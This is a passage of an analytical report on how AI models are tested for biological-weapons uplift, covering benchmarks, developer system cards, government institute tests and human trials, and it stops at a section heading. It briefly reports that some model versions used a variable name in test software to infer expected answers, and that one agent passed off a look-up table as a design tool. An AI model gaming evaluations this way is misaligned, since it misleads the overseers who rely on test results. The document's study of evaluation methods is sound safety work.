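Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that no other method is fast enough. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, before the public release on 17 November. By contrast, the randomised trial of mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, after newer models had been released.

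Because benchmarks are quick to run, testers can also use them to influence a model before its release. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test about evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. A trial that took months could not have caught this before release.

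Benchmarks are also cheap to run on additional models once their makers have paid experts to write the questions and set a baseline. Ho and Berg regard benchmarks as the only type of test that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings.

Benchmark scores depend on the test settings, so small differences between scores from separate reports should carry little weight. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on its test of highly specialised knowledge, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol two months later implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. A different version of the model or a different set-up could explain the change. The difference of about six points is twice the gain that GPT-6.2 Astra made over its predecessor on the VCT.

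## Developers' own tests in system cards

AI companies run the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks on their own models, but they seldom decide how to release a model from benchmark scores alone. They also hire specialists to question the model, sometimes run trials with people, and compare the results with a capability threshold. They publish the outcome in a system card. Government reports often include only the conclusion that the company "could not rule out" a danger, which is easy to misread without a description of the tests.

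### How a company reaches a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the fullest public accounts of a developer deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold. The threshold, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next level, ASL-4, covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic judges this help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each model could stay below the threshold by being only slightly better than the one before.

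Anthropic repeats its automated tests on versions of the model from different points in training. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Testing these shows what the model can do rather than how reliably it refuses, which matters because somebody may later find a way past the refusals. Anthropic bases its decision on the highest score that any version reached. Human trials are slower and can fall behind the model's development. The trials of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, used an early version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

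An internal team then writes a report on what the model can do, and a second internal team criticises the report. Both documents go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the company's safety policy. These two people decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside specialists wrote several of the tests and marked others, but they do not make this decision.

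### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's human trial was a planning exercise with no laboratory work. Groups of eight to ten contractors, recruited through the firms SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic has not published.

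The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio to the control group's score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant, with or without a model, made critical mistakes.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be reassuring. The results support that judgment, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit.

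The upper limit is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, and that the card does not give the range of possible scores. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, but adding 80 points to 25% gives 105%. If the maximum score was 100%, no group could have met either criterion against this baseline. The trial's result could then have been reassuring or inconclusive, but could not have shown significant additional risk.

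The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte staff over three days | No number; the experts' judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors remained |
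| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not reached |
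| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

One of the virology scores is above the level Anthropic said would count as evidence for the dangerous ability. But Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than two earlier Claude models, which had each beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considers the marking of that test unreliable. No formula combines the seven results, so somebody had to decide how much each should count.

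Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. It called the safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action" because it had not determined that Opus 4 passed the ASL-3 threshold. It had ruled out ASL-4 for both models.

Few companies had anything comparable to publish. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July survey of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. It seems to leave out older work, since Ho and Berg mention a trial Meta ran for its Llama 3 model.

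### What "cannot rule out" means

A safety test can support the claim that a model has a dangerous ability or the claim that it lacks one, but many results support neither. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was to add safeguards in these inconclusive cases, and to go without them only if it had good evidence of safety. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained that the company added safeguards because it was not sure it could rule out severe bioweapon risks, though it was not certain that the model posed them.

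The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects the strength of the evidence as much as the model's capabilities. Developers would reach the same verdict about a harmless model if their tests were imprecise enough, and a trial with eight to ten people in each group is imprecise. Citing the phrase as a finding of danger is a mistake, because it means only that the tests did not show the model to be safe.

The phrase is still somewhat informative. Earlier models did badly enough on these tests for Anthropic to rule out the risk with confidence, but Anthropic later wrote that it could no longer do so because performance had improved. The company had therefore lost one piece of evidence for safety, which is a good reason for precaution even though the true uplift could be small.

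OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, for a somewhat different reason. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High for biology. A month earlier, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it reasoned that its previous models were already very close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it even if none looked important alone.

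The tests behind this decision also had mixed results. With its safeguards removed, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and still did worse than the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with it and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

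OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it measured something different from Anthropic's. The participants had backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology, and took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous topics. For one quiz they had search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use a pre-release version of ChatGPT Agent with safeguards. Average scores on the first topic were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the second, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

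OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no significant evidence of one (p-values of 0.95 and 0.99). Values so close to 1 are also fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, although a modest benefit on the first topic remains possible. Because the safeguards were on, the result mainly shows how much help an ordinary user could get. It is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 63% and 25%, because the two companies measured different things.

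OpenAI took the same precaution in August 2025 with GPT-5. It described the model's reasoning version as near the High threshold, so it also tested a variant that spends more computation on each answer. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think instead triggered an early-warning alert, which the company sets below its actual threshold to give itself time to prepare. The alert is therefore weaker evidence about whether the model had reached the threshold itself.

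Neither the Opus 4 card nor the ChatGPT Agent card reports that its model meets a threshold for biological risk. OpenAI has drawn that stronger conclusion about hacking. In 2026 it first announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" under its framework. By September it had more evidence, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

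### Newer models and harder judgements

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed its biological thresholds and was asking whether its models reached the higher one, CB-2. The lower threshold, CB-1, is close to the old ASL-3 and covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

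For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. It also said it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall risk assessment. This is a sensible use of effort, but outsiders may learn less about whether novices get real help, which is the question most government reports address.

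In the main trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the published literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also ran the model five times without a person, bringing the total to 33 submissions.

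The protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the control group's. The model on its own averaged 4.0. Anthropic had said it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable. The best human protocol had two critical failures, so nobody wrote one that would have worked.

The trial gives reasonable evidence that the model helps trained biologists with a written task, but little evidence about novices, who did not take part, or about laboratory work. The comparison between models is also uncertain. People using Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours, but one could spread them over four days and the other over three. The groups were also small, so the difference may have nothing to do with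 the models.

In a second exercise, which Anthropic describes as an uplift trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological event. Expert graders judged whether the plans were workable and how much the model had contributed. No plan was both likely to succeed and greatly helped by the model, and the graders found the results consistent with those from earlier models. The exercise had no control group doing the same task without the model, so it can show whether the plans were good but can't properly measure what the model added.

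More than a dozen experts also red-teamed the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several noticed that the model seemed most helpful in the areas they knew least. One of them suggested that this may be because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The same problem could affect any test in which users judge how useful the advice was.

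Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, but acknowledged that the model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so the conclusion relied more on trends and people's impressions. Anthropic also conceded that, on "a very literal reading" of its policy, this model and many others already gave significant help to dangerous groups by making them more productive. It had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. The clarification is defensible, but it shows how much a threshold depends on how the company interprets its own policy.

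The conclusions have since become more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This is a much stronger claim than being unable to exclude a risk, but it is still the company's judgement and concerns experienced groups rather than novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, places the model above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one. An outside review by MCNAIR noted that this decision relied heavily on tests that need human experts, and asked for third-party testing and larger human trials.

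OpenAI's thresholds have become hard to apply as well. For the High level, it mostly uses the 80th percentile of expert scores, which about one expert in five beats. GPT-6 Astra passed this threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test (56% against a threshold of 31%) and on troubleshooting questions based on experts' unpublished protocols (48% against 36%). It fell short on a test about errors in published protocols (41% against 54%).

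A fourth test covered knowledge that people usually pick up only in the laboratory. Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, and the true figure is presumably between the two. The threshold was also unusually strict, because OpenAI compared the model with the most common expert answer to each question. The ChatGPT Agent card gives the 80th percentile of individual experts on this test as 63%, the same as Astra's unadjusted score.

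OpenAI has begun using unpublished experimental data, which a model cannot have seen in training, to test for the higher, Critical level. One task is to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on this task, below the threshold of 0.60, and fell short on three other design-related tests. OpenAI acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult, and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect. No one else had the transcripts needed to notice this.

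### What the cards leave out

Readers of a system card need enough detail to judge whether a test was any good. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's checklist has 28 items, some of them alternatives, and covers six areas: why the test is relevant to a threat, how its makers built and marked it, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the company interpreted the results.

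When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the system card. Anthropic already withholds some thresholds and results but gives its full assessment to its outside testing partners. A signed statement from one of those partners would assure readers that someone outside the company had seen the withheld material.

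*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to three system cards from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the reporting separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

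All three cards scored low. On its best-reported test, the Opus 4 card at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini card never met more than 5 of 19. The cards came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have followed it. But Reed and colleagues had chosen these cards because they were among the most detailed available, and other companies published less or nothing.

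Companies could easily add much of the missing information, because another company had already published the equivalent. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each item from any of the three cards, they found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. The other seven were missing from all three cards. No card included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or a concrete description of what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

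Some omissions change what a reader would conclude. The Gemini card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model scored higher than experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is inexact because the experts took the virology test in a harder format.

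The test format used in the o3 system card hid an improvement over the older o1. OpenAI reported 59% for both models on an early, easier form of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio later found o3 about nine points ahead on the harder form. A government official who read only the card would have seen no progress between the two models.

STREAM assesses only how well a company reports a test, so a useless benchmark could score well if it were described perfectly. The comparison also covers only benchmarks. It leaves out human trials and red-teaming, which weighed heavily in the decision on Opus 4.

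Ho and Berg examined the wider set of tests for Epoch AI and found the trials and red-teaming harder to assess than the benchmarks. Benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, and for benchmarks without a public description, readers had little to rely on beyond the company's own account. Ho and Berg doubt that information hazards explain every omission, since knowing the maximum score in a trial would not enable anyone to build a weapon.

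Developers' own tests are also hard to compare across companies, a problem that better reporting by one company would not solve. Each developer runs its private tests on its own models, so nobody outside knows how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. In June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A model with no reported danger may simply have been tested less thoroughly.

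Ho and Berg find that written trials, like benchmarks, mostly miss the physical obstacles to an attack. Anthropic largely agrees about its own trial, calling text-based trials much weaker proxies than real situations. It says it relies on a probabilistic model to estimate what a given score would mean in practice. The card does not include that model, which is needed to connect a 63% score on a written plan to real-world risk.

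### Which way the incentives run

A developer has reasons to understate what its model can do, since a finding of danger can delay a release and lead to safeguards that annoy paying customers. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch the user to a weaker model. Anthropic has kept such safeguards anyway. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it developed the more restricted Fable models because Mythos-level abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity could be misused.

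System cards can be unreliable even if nobody intends to mislead. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually write them on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. They also cite cases from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. They do not accuse any AI company of doing the same, but these cases are a reason not to rely on a seller's tests alone.

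David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned in protest by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he was well placed to know how the system cards were put together, but it concerns the company's culture and does not by itself show that any biological result was wrong.

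Companies' reasons to overstate the risk are less direct. A warning that a model might help somebody make a weapon also advertises the model's capability, and a company that presents itself as careful benefits when people see it taking precautions. Once it has built the safeguards, applying them to another model takes less work. These incentives could make a company quicker to announce that it cannot exclude a risk, but they give it less reason to publish a damaging result in detail.

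The Opus 4 decision is evidence that developers don't always play down danger. Anthropic could have cited a trial result within its own acceptable range as grounds for releasing the model without extra safeguards, but it added them anyway. The later judgements about CB-2 are a harder test of its candour, because the evidence is less firm and a finding that the model had crossed the higher threshold would presumably require more of the company. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting in June 2026 that the judgement had become much less clear, but outsiders still cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

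Developers can reply that nobody else can do this work. Before release, only the company has the model and can produce a version without safeguards. A test on the public product would measure refusals along with ability. If outsiders tested a model only after release, customers would already have access to it by the time a danger was found.

Companies' access to versions of their models without safeguards is a good reason for them to run tests, but a weaker reason to leave the testing to them, since they can give outsiders the same access. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent. Eight people from SecureBio used a helpful-only version and found that it gave some new kinds of help that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. OpenAI published this finding in the same system card as the results of its novice quizzes, which were more reassuring.

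Access of this kind still depends on the company. ChatGPT Agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it, and it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of running a long series of searches. Its scores on two of the tests fell below o3's. The testers could report the change but could not restore the earlier version and rerun the questions.

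## Tests run by government institutes

State institutes depend on companies in much the same way when they test a model before release. UK AISI's *Blog* describes the institute's security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary". Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere agreed to work with AISI as part of broader memoranda of understanding with the British government, and that Google DeepMind has a research partnership with AISI. Microsoft followed in May 2026. Beaumont does not say how long AISI may keep a model, which versions it can ask for, or what it may publish.

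Beaumont believes that developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous. The tests also help developers find weaknesses in their safeguards. AISI's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens, which the companies could then try to fix.

### What happens during a test

The clearest public accounts of the procedure come from two joint exercises in late 2024 by AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which became CAISI in 2025. In one, the institutes had limited time to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks, read through the results by hand and fixed any faults in their own prompts or software that were limiting the model's performance. They then ran the full tests and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

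In the next exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public product. The model had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build in ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version.

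These limits mostly lower the results. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them for a task, gives them less computing time than they could use, and does not always build special software around them. In 2026 it reported that raising the computing limit changes how capable an AI agent appears. An institute may also have only a short time to test a model before release, while customers have months to find out what works.

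AISI keeps its questions private and shares its full results with a fairly small audience. It discusses its findings day to day with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also compares models with the companies' own risk thresholds, but the Trends Report does not include the results.

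### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes ran separate biology tests on each model, but only the American institute published its results. Both joint reports state that the British institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither gives a reason.

US AISI used LAB-Bench, the public collection of multiple-choice questions that includes ProtocolQA. It chose five of the eight question sets and compared the models with PhD-level experts. On two of the sets, the models could write and run code because the experts had also had software.

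| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (with software) | 600 | Slightly better than experts | Somewhat below experts |
| Planning cloning experiments (with software) | 33 | Well below experts | Below experts |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Well below experts | Below experts |
| Figures from research papers | 181 | Well below experts | Below experts |
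| Tables from research papers | 244 | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |

The questions are public and the methods are detailed, so readers can find the weaknesses. The cloning set is so small that a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The result also depended on how many attempts the testers allowed. When US AISI ran o1 on the set 20 times and used its most frequent answer to each question, the model matched the experts.

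US AISI also checked whether the models were getting answers by elimination. It rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions to have no answer options, and scores generally fell. But some of the new failures were trivial, such as when o1 gave a length of 380 and the answer key had 379.

These were useful tests of a research assistant, but they revealed little about weapons. US AISI deliberately left out questions about plainly dangerous work, and Ho and Berg note that LAB-Bench was not designed to measure risky abilities. US AISI remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk, and called for laboratory studies with people. AISI's unpublished half may have tested this risk more directly, but outsiders cannot check.

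### Knowledge and written protocols

A year later, the Trends Report gave AISI's first public overview of its biology results. In its best-known comparison, the leading models beat "PhD-level experts" by up to 60% in relative terms. The experts averaged 38% on the biology questions, so the best model scored about 61%. On the subset about troubleshooting experiments, a lead of almost 90% over the experts' average of 44% means a score of a little over 80%.

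The experts held doctorates in relevant subjects or had equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know a great deal about biological threats but have little laboratory experience. The report does not give the number of experts or how many came from policy. The institute repeated most tests ten times per model, but the report explains how error bars were calculated only for the models' scores.

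To test longer answers, AISI asks a model to write a complete laboratory protocol, which would take an expert several hours. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the marking worked in late 2024. Experts wrote a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, each including all the requirements of the levels below it. Another AI model then went through the rubric and stopped at the first level the answer failed. It did this ten times, and the median was the score. An answer that scored below 5 lacked a fundamental component, and one that scored 5 or more counted as "feasible".

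In the example that Pencharz and colleagues published, a harmless task about genetically engineering petunias, the AI marker's scores were too high. It rated 86% of the protocols from o1-preview, an early version of o1, as feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of the answers that had passed, they lowered the scores of more than 70%, mainly because the marker had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a named one. Pencharz and colleagues do not report how many of these fell below 5, and they question whether the missing name mattered much in practice. They also found that the marker sometimes credited an answer with information it did not contain, and could mark down a valid method that was not in the rubric.

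AISI had a stronger check by the time of the Trends Report, since it had tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work. This is good evidence that a model can write a usable protocol. But the report omits how many protocols AISI tested and how many failed, so readers cannot tell how often a "feasible" score is right.

### The trial with non-experts

For AISI's main published result on uplift, people without expertise wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet.

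In *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the news site Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. How much likelier the AI group was to succeed depends on the internet group's success rate, which the Trends Report does not give. The table shows the results for a few success rates, chosen for illustration.

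| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

So "almost five times" would be about right only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI, in which case most people with AI would have failed too. If half of the internet group succeeded, the relative gain would be much smaller, but most of the AI group would have written a feasible protocol. A government would want to know which of these happened.

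The confidence interval, 2.8 to 7.9, gives some idea of the trial's size. If it is an ordinary 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, with each protocol counted once, the trial needed at least about 260 protocols for an interval that narrow. That would make it much bigger than the company trials with eight to ten people in each group. But the report does not describe the design, and a trial in which each person wrote several protocols could have reached the same precision with fewer people.

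It also does not name the models, say whether their safeguards were on, or give the time allowed and the participants' education. It is unclear whether human experts or an AI marker judged these protocols. The comparison might still hold if the marker was equally lenient to both groups, but AI models tend to write long answers that look complete, and a marker that overrates such answers would exaggerate the uplift.

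Transformer also reported that AISI had tested this ability in a wet lab. The Trends Report describes laboratory checks on selected AI-written protocols, but does not state that anyone carried out the protocols the non-experts wrote.

### Novices in the laboratory

The Trends Report goes further in one sentence, which says AISI's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a language model. This would be some of the most important evidence in the debate because it concerns work with real materials, but it is also the least documented. The report doesn't describe the tasks, mention a comparison group, or give the number of participants, the success rate or the margin of error. The claim would be true even if only two people out of fifty had succeeded, or if the same number could have succeeded with a search engine.

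AISI also reports that participants who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed, and treats this as a sign that the advice helped. It may well have helped, but more determined people also tend to ask more questions, and someone whose experiment fails on the first day has less reason to keep asking. Only a comparison with people who had no model could separate these explanations.

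AISI wrote that it hoped to release more of these results, but its blog lists only two posts on chemistry and biology in 2026, both from 26 October, and neither is about the novices. Information hazards are a poor explanation for leaving out the number of participants and the success rate in each group, because those figures would not help anyone make a weapon. The large laboratory trial published in February 2026 disclosed both. AISI may be waiting to finish a paper, or may have promised confidentiality to the companies involved. Until it publishes, this finding deserves less weight than the trial of written protocols.

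### Designing plasmids

The report's main negative finding is that models struggled to design a complete plasmid (a small ring of DNA), for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI gave models web search and specialist software and tested whether they could find the necessary sequences in online databases. In the easier version it supplied the database references, and in the harder one the model had to work out what it needed. Models improved at both versions.

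AISI nevertheless suggests that AI help might cut the work from weeks to days. It does not describe an experiment that timed people with and without AI, so this looks like an expert estimate. It also publishes no success rate for complete designs, so it is hard to judge how close the models came to producing one.

The finding covers models released up to October 2025 and may no longer hold. On a later set of related tasks, agents using frontier models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists at well-documented technical procedures, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. The agents' results were more mixed where the work needed biological creativity. These tasks differ from AISI's, so the two sets of results cannot show a trend. But officials who cite the plasmid result in late 2026 as evidence of what models cannot do are relying on tests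 of old models.

### AISI's newer biology work

One of the two posts from October 2026 presents *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological design tools from a published description. Seven of its eleven authors work at AISI and four at SecureBio. The paper is far more open than the Trends Report, naming the four models and giving the score of every attempt.

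Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper about the tool. The researchers compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5's versions of a tool that designs protein sequences averaged 109.5% of the original's score, and all four models roughly matched a commercial tool for designing molecules. The average cost per attempt ranged from about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

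The results for the hardest tool show why it matters that outsiders can see this much detail. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the agent had built a look-up table of known protein structures instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached at most 60%, with designs of a suspiciously narrow type. A pooled chart of the best scores without model names, like those in the Trends Report, could have made it look as if AI had mastered the task.

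The paper does not name the commercial tool, and the models may have drawn on training data about the two public tools. The results exclude Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because it refused the work. The experiment is relevant to whether restricting access to a design tool keeps it from people who would misuse it, but it had no human participants and did not measure uplift for someone trying to make a weapon.

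AISI also published reports on individual models on its blog in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but these are about hacking. The blog lists no similar report on biology for either model, although their developers' system cards cover biology at length.

### CAISI since 2024

The American institute, now called CAISI, still has a role in biology. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the government's July 2025 plan has CAISI lead national security tests of frontier models, in partnership with developers and with agencies that know about biological risks. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions briefing CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards. CSIS, a Washington think tank, urges the government to fund CAISI's continuing work in this area in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.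 These sources show that the work exists, but they contain no scores to compare with the 2024 LAB-Bench results.

CAISI has also tested Chinese models. In July 2026, it and AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment covered hacking and found Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models. Because it covered hacking, it does not show how much Kimi K3 could help with biology.

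A biology assessment of a model like Kimi K3 would be valuable because the model is open-weight. Anyone can download and run it, and the developer's safeguards offer less protection once people have their own copy. Testing it would also avoid the access problem, since an institute could do so without anyone's permission and take as long as it likes. The institutes may have done this work and kept it private.

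### How independent the institutes are

AISI and CAISI do not sell models, and they can ask models from competing companies the same questions, as AISI has done with more than 30 systems. But the Trends Report leaves out the model names, so only people with access to the fuller results can compare the companies.

Government staff can also hold security clearances and use information that companies are not allowed to see. AISI works with British defence science agencies, which should help it choose tests that resemble real threats, though outsiders cannot verify this. For the o1 exercise, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency read the transcripts of the hacking tests, but the joint report describes no similar outside review for biology.

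The institutes need a company's consent to test its models, and this is the weak point of the arrangement. A company that disliked an institute's findings could offer less time with its next model, or none, so an institute that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful in public. The joint reports, the Trends Report and Beaumont's review mention no case in which a company restricted access for this reason or suppressed a biology result. But this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because AISI publishes so few biology results for individual models that nobody would notice if one were missing.

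The British government's agreements with AI companies go beyond safety testing, and a public dispute over a dangerous model could complicate the rest of the relationship. That gives the government some reason to downplay risks, while an institute whose job is to study AI risks has some reason to find risks worth studying. Both incentives are less direct than a company's interest in releasing its own product. AISI's results are therefore a real check on the system cards, at least for the officials who can read them in full.

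## Controlled trials with human participants

Several research groups have published uplift studies in much more detail than AISI did. Most of these studies randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Apart from chance differences, the two sets of participants should differ only in their access to AI, so a gap in performance too large for chance to explain is evidence of uplift.

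The results depend heavily on what the participants had to do. The 2024 trials used written plans and found no clear effect. In February 2026, one trial found a large effect on biology questions answered at a computer, and another found at most a modest effect in a real laboratory.

### The first trials, in 2024

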